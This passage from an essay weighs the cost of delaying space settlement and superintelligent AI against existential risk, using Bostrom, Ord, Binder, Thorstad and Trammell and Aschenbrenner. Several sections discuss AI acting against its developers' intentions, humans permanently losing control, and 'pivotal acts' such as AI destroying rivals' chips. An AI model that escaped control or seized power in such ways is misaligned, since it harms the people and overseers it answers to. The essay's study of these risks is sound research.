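If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Many people doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious, so he also gives a figure for biological humans. If each star supported ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives, over a thousand times the Earth's present population. He sets aside a much higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the usable energy now going to waste, and no known technology comes close to doing that.

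The estimate that a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives counts a century of settlement at its full size. The first century would produce only a few colonies, since the Virgo cluster alone is about 50 million light years away, but starting late also postpones every later stage. Settlement therefore spends a century less at full size, just as a therapy launched a year late loses a year of its mature benefit. This holds only if the resources run down regardless of when settlement begins, so that the end date doesn't move.

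How fast cosmic resources run down depends on how well a civilisation could use them. Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that stars will turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into starlight. Dropping matter into a black hole would release 5.7 percent of its mass as light, at least 57 times as much. If a civilisation learns to do that, the starlight wasted before it reaches the stars will hardly matter, because nearly all the energy will still be there. Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ would then be far too high, and the main loss from delay would be the galaxies that could no longer be reached.

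### The share lost each year

Galaxies go out of reach because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. A light signal sent today could eventually reach any galaxy that is now within 16.5 billion light years, and Ord puts the number of these at roughly 20 billion. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost each year is about three times the share of the radius:

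3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion.

Ord estimates that humanity loses the chance to reach about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. That is about one part in 5 billion of all reachable galaxies each year. By his estimates, the total falls slowly even over longer delays.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | About 1 in 5,000 |
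| 10 million years | About 1 in 500 |
| 100 million years | About 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | About 1 in 5 |
| 10 billion years | About 4 in 5 |
| 150 billion years | All but 55 galaxies |

The shares are nearly the same for all ships travelling at 2 percent of the speed of light or faster, although slower ships reach far fewer galaxies to begin with.

In a blog post with the same title as Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) reached a similar answer using much less cosmology. The universe is more than 10 billion years old, so its usable resources are very unlikely to be shrinking by much more than one part in 10 billion a year. If they had been shrinking by one part in a million a year, practically nothing would be left by now. Ord's figure is about twice Christiano's limit, which is close agreement for such a rough method.

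The share matters more than the number of galaxies because a decision about delay compares two prospects for the same universe. Let V be the value of everything humanity could achieve in space and p the chance that it survives to do so. Setting out now is worth p × V on average. Suppose waiting loses a share s of the galaxies but raises the chance of survival by g. Waiting is then worth (p + g) × (1 − s) × V, which is higher if, roughly,

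g ÷ p > s.

V cancels, so this choice doesn't depend on whether the galaxies could hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸ minds. A bigger universe raises the loss from delay and the loss from extinction by the same factor.

A ten-year delay loses about one part in 500 million of the galaxies we could reach. If the chance of survival is 80 percent now, a delay that raises it to 80.00000016 percent makes up for that loss. Making ships faster by one part in 1.5 billion would also make up for it, because the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of a ship's range. This is why Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects "a grand strategy of haste", although galaxies move out of reach each year.

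### One percentage point of risk

Bostrom's paper begins by arguing for speed but concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause would last years or decades. If space will be usable for at least a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses at most 1 percent of the total value.

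On Ord's figures, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would make up for about 50 million years of delay, or more if survival is far from certain. For example, raising the chance from 80 to 81 percent increases the expected value of the future by 1.25 percent, which would make up for roughly 60 million years.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should "Minimize existential risk!", but he does not say that they should go slowly. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be a mistake if it made extinction more likely by even one in 500 million. Nobody can estimate risks that finely, so in practice the lost galaxies hardly affect the decision, which depends on whether a delay makes the world safer or more dangerous. A delay that does neither is a pure loss, though it loses only a tiny share of the total.

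Waiting itself carries some risk. The fossil record suggests that natural disasters have less than a one in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity in any century. Even if the chance were a hundredth of that limit, or one in 100,000, it would be 500 times the share of galaxies lost in a century.

Arithmetic with numbers this large can lead to conclusions few people would accept. At 10³⁸ lives a century, a billion years holds 10⁴⁵ lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10³⁰ would save 10¹⁵ lives on average, over 100,000 times the number of people alive. Someone who followed the calculation strictly would let everyone who now has cancer die for that tiny change in the odds. It is reasonable to doubt whether anyone should act on probabilities so small that no evidence could support them. The calculation also leaves out whatever people are owed apart from good results. Ord says that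 his own mathematics of the long-term future does not cover unbreakable rules.

### Discounting, crowded galaxies and bad lives

Bostrom assumes that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. Discounting future benefits makes delay much worse compared with risk, even though it makes the distant future less important. With a discount rate of 3 percent, putting off a stream of benefits by one year lowers its present value by about 3 percent instead of one part in 5 billion. If survival is otherwise almost certain, raising its probability by one percentage point then justifies about four months of delay, rather than 50 million years. An economist who discounts heavily therefore has more reason to hurry than a utilitarian who does not discount.

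Such an economist would give the galaxies almost no weight. Even at a discount rate of 0.001 percent a year, 10³⁸ lives that begin 50 million years from now count for far less than one life today. Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive some discounting, and he has a point about places closer to home. By his figures, the Sun alone could power 10²⁵ minds. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, that many minds a thousand years from now would still count for more than a trillion lives today.

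Ord explains that the usual reasons for discounting money don't apply to the value of lives. A dollar now is worth more than a dollar next year partly because one can invest it in the meantime and partly because people will probably be richer by then, but neither fact makes next year's pain hurt less. In experiments, people are roughly indifferent to when others, such as future generations, receive benefits, though some people prefer to have their own treats early. The possibility that humanity won't survive is a better reason to give later benefits less weight, but the calculation already includes the chance of survival.

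Bostrom also assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. Someone might hold that once a single galaxy is full of happy people, filling another adds very little. Losing three of the other galaxies each year would then be trivial, while extinction would still lose nearly everything. On that view, people should accept an even longer delay for the same gain in safety. Bostrom replies that his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of what is good adds up, which seems right.

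His remaining assumption is that the lives would be worth living. He calls it weak, because a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely give its members at least a tolerable life. But people don't always do what they easily could. Rich countries could give farm animals decent lives and mostly haven't. If the settlers spread misery, a delay would be a benefit. Even if this is unlikely, the quality of what humanity does in space matters more than when it sets out, because an improvement of one part in 5 billion is enough to justify a year's wait.

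### If faster progress brings the end sooner

Humans can't change how quickly galaxies recede, but their actions may affect when humanity ends. The value of faster progress therefore depends on whether progress itself brings about that end, as Ord argued in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*.

The two cases are easy to compare in symbols. Let v₀ be the value of a year at present and v₁ the value of humanity's last year. In the fuller mathematical version, Ord shows that moving all progress forward by one year changes the total value of the future by approximately

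- v₁ − v₀, if the end date is fixed;
- −v₀, if the end also comes a year sooner.

Suppose this year is worth 1 unit and civilisation's last year is worth 10. If an asteroid will end civilisation on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year gains 9 units. If a future weapon will end it soon after being invented, the same advance loses 1 unit. Ord compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

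He thinks economists have tended to miss this because progress often continues forever in their models. In an endless future there is always a better year to bring forward, and nobody asks what happens when the years run out. He finds that "troublingly reminiscent of a Ponzi scheme".

Ord does not conclude that progress is bad, and he considers the chance that the end date is fixed a promising way to rescue the case for it. In the example above, a 10 percent chance is enough for faster progress to break even, since a 10 percent chance of gaining 9 units balances a 90 percent chance of losing 1. The better the final years, the smaller the chance needed. If Bostrom's 10²³ flesh-and-blood settlers are living equally good lives at the end, the last year is worth over ten trillion times as much as a present one, and a chance of less than one in ten trillion would be enough.

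But that argument works only if humanity reaches the final years. If someone is going to invent a weapon that wipes out humanity in 2150, before anyone has left the solar system, bringing all progress forward by a year only moves the disaster to 2149, and no one settles space in either case. The cosmic argument for speed therefore applies only to futures in which humanity has already survived the dangers it creates.

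Even then, arriving a year early gains about one year at the final level, whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. But reducing the risk of extinction protects the whole span. Ord calculates that for a species with a million years ahead of it, a year's progress is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in safety would be much easier to achieve, because advancing everything by a year might take extra effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive.

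### A million years to think

If delay loses so little on the cosmic scale, humanity could take a very long time to decide what to do with the universe. The forum post *What is existential security* sets out three phases that Ord proposes. Humanity would first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It would then hold a long reflection, in which people settle what is worth doing before they do anything irreversible, such as sending out settlers who can never be called back. Only then would it try to achieve its potential. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage in which Ord imagines people who are finally safe taking their time over "what we truly desire".

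The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, lists widely varying proposals for how long the reflection should last. Ord has suggested centuries or more, a 2019 research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the philosopher William MacAskill perhaps a million. At Ord's rate of loss, 500 years would put one galaxy in 10 million out of reach, 50,000 years one in 100,000, and a million years one in 5,000. If a million years of thought made the settled universe even 0.02 percent better, the improvement would make up for the lost galaxies.

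The control needed to enforce a long delay, and the risk that the delay never ends, are probably worse than the loss of galaxies. Hanson argues that many small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes so broad that reversing them would be enormously expensive. Stopping all such change for centuries would take global control "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than preventing a few specific disasters like nuclear war or pandemics, according to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion. He thinks it would amount to a world government. People raised in a static world of debate might come to think it ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever.

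This objection is serious because a reflection that never ends would waste nearly everything. A 1 percent chance of getting stuck is as bad as a delay of 50 million years. For a million-year reflection, a risk of getting stuck greater than one in 5,000 would outweigh the loss of galaxies, and it is hard to imagine any institution reliable enough to keep the risk below that.

Supporters of delay could ask for much less control by letting people change how they live on Earth and forbidding only departures for other stars. But a fast ship with a few years' start may be impossible to catch, so the ban would have to stop every launch. If the chance of an unauthorised launch were one in a million each year, the chance of at least one launch would be 63 percent over a million years but only about one in 2,000 over 500 years. A short reflection is therefore much more realistic than a long one, and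 most of what people can learn by thinking may come early anyway.

Some participants in the discussion of Hanson's post accepted that a long reflection would be grim but thought alternatives such as AI destroying humanity or competition steadily eroding human values would be worse. Others pointed out that most of history was static by modern standards, so people may be better suited to a slow world than Hanson supposes. Another participant objected that if advanced AI arrives within a century or two, a debate lasting many centuries will finish too late to guide it. Ord partly answers this objection by putting safety before the reflection, but the values people build into their AI systems while pursuing safety may already decide much of what the reflection was meant to settle.

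Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a related criticism from political theory in *Liberalism Forever*. They argue that proposals like the long reflection sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice. They would rather rely on markets and democracy, which find better arrangements through constant adjustment. Marx correctly saw that early industrial capitalism was pushing down wages and concentrating power, but he did not foresee the welfare state. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have worked out by reflection that jobs like ultrasound technician might replace coal mining.

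Their example does not fit space settlement perfectly. Voters could correct the mistakes of industrial capitalism because the people and factories stayed where they were, but they can't recall a ship that left a thousand years ago. Still, the example shows why thinking is a poor substitute for experience. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a forum post, similarly doubts that lack of time to think is humanity's main problem. The long reflection differs from gradualism here, because Burke's method of learning from each step requires change to continue. Hanson himself allows that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" before especially important decisions, which is close to what most gradualists want.

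Any such slowdown would need a way to restrain those who refuse to wait. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* lists three possible ways for humanity to choose its future deliberately instead of leaving it to competition: a world government, strong global coordination, and conditions that make territory easier to defend than to take. Easy defence would let cautious societies survive among reckless ones without a world government. But it wouldn't stop reckless societies from reaching unclaimed galaxies first, and it would help them keep those galaxies.

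### Rivals, dark energy and a colder universe

Delay can look much worse to a single country than to humanity as a whole, partly because humans compete with each other. In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, MacAskill warns of "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs resources in space first holds them indefinitely. A country that waited ten years might then lose nearly everything it could have had, while humanity lost one part in 500 million. Goldstein and Salib doubt that first owners would keep their advantage, since Rockefeller's head start in oil didn't last. Even so, fear of losing the race could make each country hurry when all of them would do better to wait.

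Other civilisations could make delay a greater loss for everyone. In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues argued that humans have appeared surprisingly early, given that many stars will last for trillions of years. They suggested that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no room for a species like ours to appear later. They estimated that if humans also expand, we will meet such a civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

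As a rough calculation, suppose humans and their rivals travel at the same speed and would meet in a billion years. If humans leave a year late, the rivals come a year closer and the two sides split the smaller gap, so humans lose half a year's travel in every direction where there are rivals. If rivals are on all sides, that is one part in 2 billion of the radius and about one in 670 million of the volume, seven or eight times Ord's rate. If the meeting is only 200 million years away, the loss is about one in 130 million of the volume for each year of delay. Even then, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would outweigh more than a million years of delay.

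Telescopes might give little warning of rival civilisations. Ord calculates that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would already be halfway to Earth when the first light from its expansion arrived. Christiano's argument from the age of the universe can't rule out such rivals, because they could have started expanding recently. But on the impersonal view, it doesn't matter whether the inhabitants of space descend from humans, so nothing of value is lost if rivals settle it and live as well as humans would.

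Ord's rate also depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. He assumes its density stays constant, which fits the evidence. If it grew denser as space expanded, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time than he supposes. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, ships could keep reaching new galaxies without limit, and a late start would put none of them permanently out of reach.

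A civilisation might even gain by waiting. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and getting colder. In 500 billion years it will be about a trillion times colder, so the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković argued in 2017 that advanced civilisations might therefore lie dormant until the universe cools, and estimated that they could eventually do about 10³⁰ times as much computing. If that is right, and happy lives can run on computers, almost all the value in the universe would lie in the very distant future.

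This would be a reason to delay using resources, but not collecting them. By the time space had cooled that much, every galaxy outside the small group around the Milky Way would be out of reach, so a patient civilisation would want to send out its ships early and switch almost everything off on arrival.

Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that even the waiting is unnecessary. Sandberg and his colleagues had assumed that a computer must release its waste heat into the background of space. For now, the universe is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state, and a computer can transfer its disorder to that matter instead. Each bit of remaining order allows a computer to erase one bit, whatever the temperature of space, so the same order supports no more computation later than it does today. If they are right, waiting for space to cool brings no gain to offset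 the galaxies lost in the meantime.

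## What if waiting is itself dangerous?

A few decades' delay puts so few galaxies out of reach that the cosmic argument depends on whether the delay makes humanity safer. It might make humanity less safe, because people who wait for a safer way to make a change remain exposed to existing dangers in the meantime.

### State risk and step risk

Suppose a town sits below a cracked dam that has a 1 percent chance of bursting each winter. Engineers can repair it, but the drilling has a 5 percent chance of making it collapse. The winter danger is a state risk, which accumulates the longer a condition lasts. Drilling carries a step risk, which comes from making a change, however long the change takes.

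Spreading the same drilling over three years instead of one would make it no safer, and the town would go through two more winters. Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to find a better method. Suppose a year of research would cut the drilling risk to 3 percent. The total risk, including the extra winter, would be about 4 percent, which is lower than the 5 percent risk of drilling now. But if the research took ten years, the total would be over 10 percent, even if it cut the drilling risk to 1 percent.

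Nuclear weapons kept ready for launch are a state risk. Switching on an AI far more capable than any before it is mainly a step risk, but AI creates state risk too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that the longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Slower development therefore adds state risk without reducing step risk. A pause on new models removes step risk while it lasts, but the state risk from existing models remains. A pause is therefore safer if it begins when the models already in use carry little state risk.

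Gan also estimates how much a lab could reduce risk by using extra time for safety research. In the paper's main scenario, developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of it. If the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the same development path up to a year late, that chance can fall to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. But the 75 percent is a forecasting group's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. If it doesn't improve safety at all, the delay only adds state risk.

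### The time of perils

State risk gives people the most reason to hurry during an acute risk period, a time of unusually high existential risk per year that people might be able to end. The astronomer Carl Sagan called it the time of perils. He imagined many planets whose inhabitants invent the means to destroy themselves. Some set limits and "safely pass through the time of perils", and the others perish.

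Thorstad (2022) collects estimates of the danger in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, with natural disasters contributing only about one in 10,000. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100. These are informed guesses, since there is no record of past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. Because he considers the risk so high, Ord wants humanity to reach existential security before it attempts much else.

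The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, built a strategy around the same order of events. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) argued backward from a good long-run future. Nobody knows what such a future looks like, so people need a stable period to work it out. They can't have one while extinction threatens, because irreversible decisions made under that pressure would probably be disastrous, so somebody must first end the period of acute risk. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was with an AI just capable enough to carry out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.

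Bostrom gave a more general reason to think such a period might not end by itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear fission could have been far more dangerous. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have built one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept so simple a secret for long, or confiscated all the world's glass. A few people willing to destroy cities would have been enough to make cities uninhabitable.

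Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and states can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly themselves. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

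### Half a defence

Bostrom argues that civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to protect itself against every invention of this kind, and that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention appears. Governments could build such a system in stages, but the early stages might protect nobody. If half the world's countries watched for people assembling glass-and-metal bombs, the bomb-makers could move to the other half.

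The benefit of a partial defence depends on how often people would attack. The table assumes that attacks are independent and that any one of them would be a global catastrophe.

| Attacks expected in a century without a defence | Chance of catastrophe with no defence | With a defence that stops half | With a defence that stops 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost 100% | 99% | 10% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 1% |
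| 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |

A defence that stops half of all attacks removes about half the danger if attackers are rare, but is almost worthless if they are common. Improving a defence step by step therefore works well when attackers are rare. Bostrom's examples of partial protection make most sense in that case. They include background checks on staff in some biology laboratories, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

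Building this kind of defence in stages also teaches people less than Burke would have hoped. The faults in a new school timetable show up within weeks, but a defence against a once-a-century attack may look perfect for decades even if it doesn't work.

### When to take a dangerous step

Bostrom cites Binder's minimalist 2021 model, which balances the two kinds of risk. In the model, humanity faces a background extinction risk of h a year. It can end that danger by launching a superintelligent system, but the launch has a probability p of causing extinction. While people wait, safety research reduces p at a proportional rate of r a year.

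An additional year of waiting has two effects on the chance of survival. Safety research raises it by about r × p. The background risk lowers it by about h × (1 − p), since a disaster during that year matters only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger, and the best moment to launch comes when the two are equal:

p = h ÷ (r + h).

Suppose the launch risk p starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year, which makes r about 0.105. If h is 0.1 percent, the best time to launch is when p reaches 0.001 ÷ 0.106, or 0.94 percent, which takes about 29 years. If h is 1 percent, the best time is when p reaches 8.7 percent, after about 8 years.

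| Launch date | Chance of survival if h is 0.1% | Chance of survival if h is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 80% |
| In 8 years | 91% | 84% |
| In 29 years | 96% | 74% |

With the higher background risk, waiting 29 years is worse than not waiting. If h were above about 2.6 percent, it would be best to launch immediately, despite the 20 percent risk.

Published estimates of h are mostly at the low end. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of catastrophe by 2100 works out at about 0.2 percent a year, and it includes the danger from AI, which this model counts separately in p. The economist Nicholas Stern's widely cited figure is 0.1 percent a year. At these rates, the rule implies waiting for decades if safety research keeps making progress, even though waiting is itself dangerous.

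But the value of waiting depends heavily on r. If safety research reduced p by only 1 percent of its value a year, with h at 0.1 percent, the best wait would be about 79 years, and it would raise the chance of survival only from 80 to 84 percent. If research achieved nothing, launching at once would be best in the model, whatever the odds, because a constant background risk makes extinction certain eventually. Launching at once would be foolish if people had some other way to reduce the background risk.

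The model also assumes that a successful launch ends the danger completely. If it removed only half the background risk, people would face the other half no matter when they launched, so that half should not affect the date. The rule would then use half of h, and in the 1 percent case the best wait would rise from 8 years to 14. If a successful launch reduced no other risk, safety would not be a reason to launch.

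Only humanity's survival counts in this calculation. A person who dies of old age in year 20 of the wait does not affect it.

### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Binder's example keeps the background risk constant, but the real risk changes as people invent things, and a society that advances faster gets through each dangerous stage sooner. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can therefore lower the total risk even if it raises the risk next year.

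Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology in which it has a 0.2 percent chance of dying out each year. If the stage lasts a century, the chance of surviving it is about 82 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 90 percent. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would continue forever.

They also argue that rich societies buy more safety. As people grow richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on protection. Risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" by analogy with pollution, which some economists think follows the same course as countries develop. In their simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent now and starts to fall about 25 years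 from now, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. That would be an enormous gain by the cosmic arithmetic, but it is much smaller than the gain from eight years of successful safety research in Binder's example.

Their result holds only if risk eventually falls towards zero and all technologies speed up together. In their model, risk falls towards zero only if the satisfaction people get from additional consumption levels off quickly enough. Technologies must speed up together because accelerating the design of viruses without accelerating vaccines, for example, could make things worse. The result also doesn't show that slowing AI alone would be dangerous, since other technologies would continue at their usual pace.

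Governments must also respond well, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which they don't. In their example, protective policies and tools improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Faster progress then brings dangers before the protections are ready, and can reduce humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero. This is a strong case for gradualism, because courts and regulators do need time to learn.

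The remaining condition is that danger comes from having technologies, not from developing them. If every new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, speed makes no difference to the total risk, since people run the same risks sooner. But if developing inventions side by side is more dangerous than developing them one after another, going faster increases the total risk. For example, if the yearly risk grows with the square of the speed, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles.

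Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the effect of speed is ambiguous in such cases, and say they aren't arguing against regulation. But they think slowing technology in general could lower the total risk only if a policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. Such a failure is plausible. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) argues that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, partly because most of the benefit goes to later generations and other countries.

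In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) report that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against stagnation. But if a particular rate minimises risk, anything faster is more dangerous, so gradualists can still argue that AI has already passed that rate.

### Will the danger ever end?

These arguments for hurrying all depend on there being a safer time ahead, and Thorstad thinks there probably isn't one. People usually expect high risk this century because technology has become so powerful. But it will be even more powerful in later centuries, so anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why it would.

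He shows that the value of reducing this century's risk depends on whether the risk later falls. If every century carried a 20 percent risk, humanity's expected future would be worth only about four centuries like this one. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, would then be worth a tenth of a century. The table shows what the same reduction is worth if the risk later falls to 0.01 percent a century.

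| How long the danger lasts | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 27 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

High risk alone gives people little reason to treat this century as especially important. They also have to believe that the high risk will end fairly soon and that life afterwards will be very safe.

Thorstad examines three reasons for believing this and finds each too weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people. A world government would represent at most about twenty times as many people as one of these countries, and might take extinction up to twenty times more seriously. He thinks the hypothesis needs a much larger change.

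Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but these account for very little of the risk in Ord's estimates. Climate change, another danger that settlements might reduce, adds only about one in 1,000 this century. Most of the risk comes from human technology, including engineered diseases and AI.

Thorstad considers growing wealth the best of the three arguments. But he objects that an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model treated consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from technology itself. Safety research can also backfire. Ord and others oppose developing ways to deflect asteroids, because someone might use them to steer one towards Earth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model escapes Thorstad's criticism because the danger in it rises with technology, and this does answer his objection about consumption. Thorstad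 also doubts that governments will spend what they should. That doubt is harder to answer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner share some of it.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out a fourth possibility, that AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every risk. This is a large omission, because MIRI had this route in mind and Binder's model assumes it. Thorstad's paper therefore weakens the general hope that danger will pass with time, but has little bearing on the case for launching a superintelligence early to end it.

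### Who would end it?

Gradualists can object to that route even if it would work. MIRI's researchers and their critics use the term "pivotal act" for a single action large enough to put the world on a safe course. The best-known example is using AI to destroy the specialised chips that every rival AI project depends on.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised institutions that plan to shut down all other advanced AI projects by force. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argued that a laboratory with such a plan would frighten everyone else. Rivals might then cut corners to get there first, or a government might attack the laboratory before it was ready. Critch would rather have many people and institutions each carry out part of the action needed. He accepts that this requires more coordination but thinks it involves less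 extreme risk.

A group able to stop every AI project on Earth could also impose many other things. If it made a mistake, there might be nobody strong enough to correct it. Gradualists value small steps because they leave room to correct mistakes, and they fear this kind of lock-in, a state of affairs that people can no longer change, for the same reason.

A small group may also choose a launch date that is bad for everyone else. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own risk of destruction at 1 percent a year, even if the risk of human extinction is only 0.1 percent. Under Binder's rule, it would launch after 8 years, which is 21 years before the best date for humanity. Humanity's chance of survival would then be 91 percent instead of 96 percent.

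Sharing the decision takes time, which increases state risk. Suppose a single group could launch after 8 years, with a 10 percent chance of locking in a disastrous regime, while an alliance of many countries would need 15 years but have only a 2 percent chance of doing so. With a background risk of 1 percent a year and Binder's other numbers, the chance of a good outcome is 76 percent for the group and 81 percent for the alliance. If the background risk were 3 percent a year, the group would do best to launch immediately, with a 72 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with 60 percent for the alliance.

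Defenders of pivotal acts reply that a shared process may not be available. If one AI system suddenly became far more capable than all others, nobody would have years to build an alliance. These defenders also doubt that the world will become safe unless someone deliberately acts. Critch's proposal is clearly better if AI advances slowly enough for several groups to keep up with one another, but the two sides disagree about whether it will.

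MIRI has since moved some way towards a shared solution. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), it now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. It still hopes humanity might take on a "megaproject" to end the acute risk period.

### Safety first, then slow change

Gradualists can support quick action against the danger of extinction and still want human bodies, families and governments to change slowly. MIRI put the two in that order in 2017, and so does Ord in his proposal for a long reflection.

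Once people are safe, waiting adds very little state risk. A thousand years of deliberation would carry a 63 percent chance of extinction if the risk were 0.1 percent a year, but only a one in 1,000 chance if it were 0.01 percent a century. So people who want slow change have a strong reason to end an acute risk period quickly, if they can do it without giving up the freedom to choose what comes next.

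Some defences against dangerous technology would change people's lives much more than others. Bostrom notes that some vulnerabilities close when a protective technology becomes cheap enough. A cheap device that made homemade bombs harmless, for example, would leave people free to live as they liked. Permanent surveillance of everyone, however, would itself be one of the largest changes in history. A government could promise to end it after twenty years, but if the weapons were still easy to make, the danger would return when the surveillance stopped.

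MIRI's plan was to give the first advanced AI only the abilities it needed to end the danger, and to leave larger decisions for the stable period that followed. But a system that could stop every dangerous project in the world would probably be useful for many other things, and its owners would have to resist using it for them.

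## How long should people now alive want to wait?

Binder's rule counts only humanity's survival. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom instead looks for the launch date that would be best for people alive today, and gives no weight to anyone who might be born later.

He compares humanity to a heart patient who might live for several more months without bypass surgery. The best time to operate depends on how much the patient fears the risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

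Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because people who never build it aren't safe either. They still grow old and die. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book, describes a similar argument he made earlier, that anyone who counts only present people should favour speed because advanced technology might save those people from dying within the next century.

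### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching today with never launching. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. At the yearly risk of dying he expects after a successful launch, about 0.07 percent, people would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. With a chance x that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

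(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent.

When a reader took the 97 percent as a risk Bostrom found acceptable, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later. Launching today at a 97 percent risk gives people an average of 42 years. If they could wait until the risk fell to 50 percent, those still alive would get an average of 700 years.

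### When to stop waiting

His second model lets people choose the date. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of dying before the launch (1 ÷ 40, or 0.025) and m₁ the risk after a successful one (1 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.0007). The launch would kill everyone with probability p₀ today, and safety research reduces that probability at a rate r. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its value each year, r is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. Someone who waits t years can expect to live

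E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

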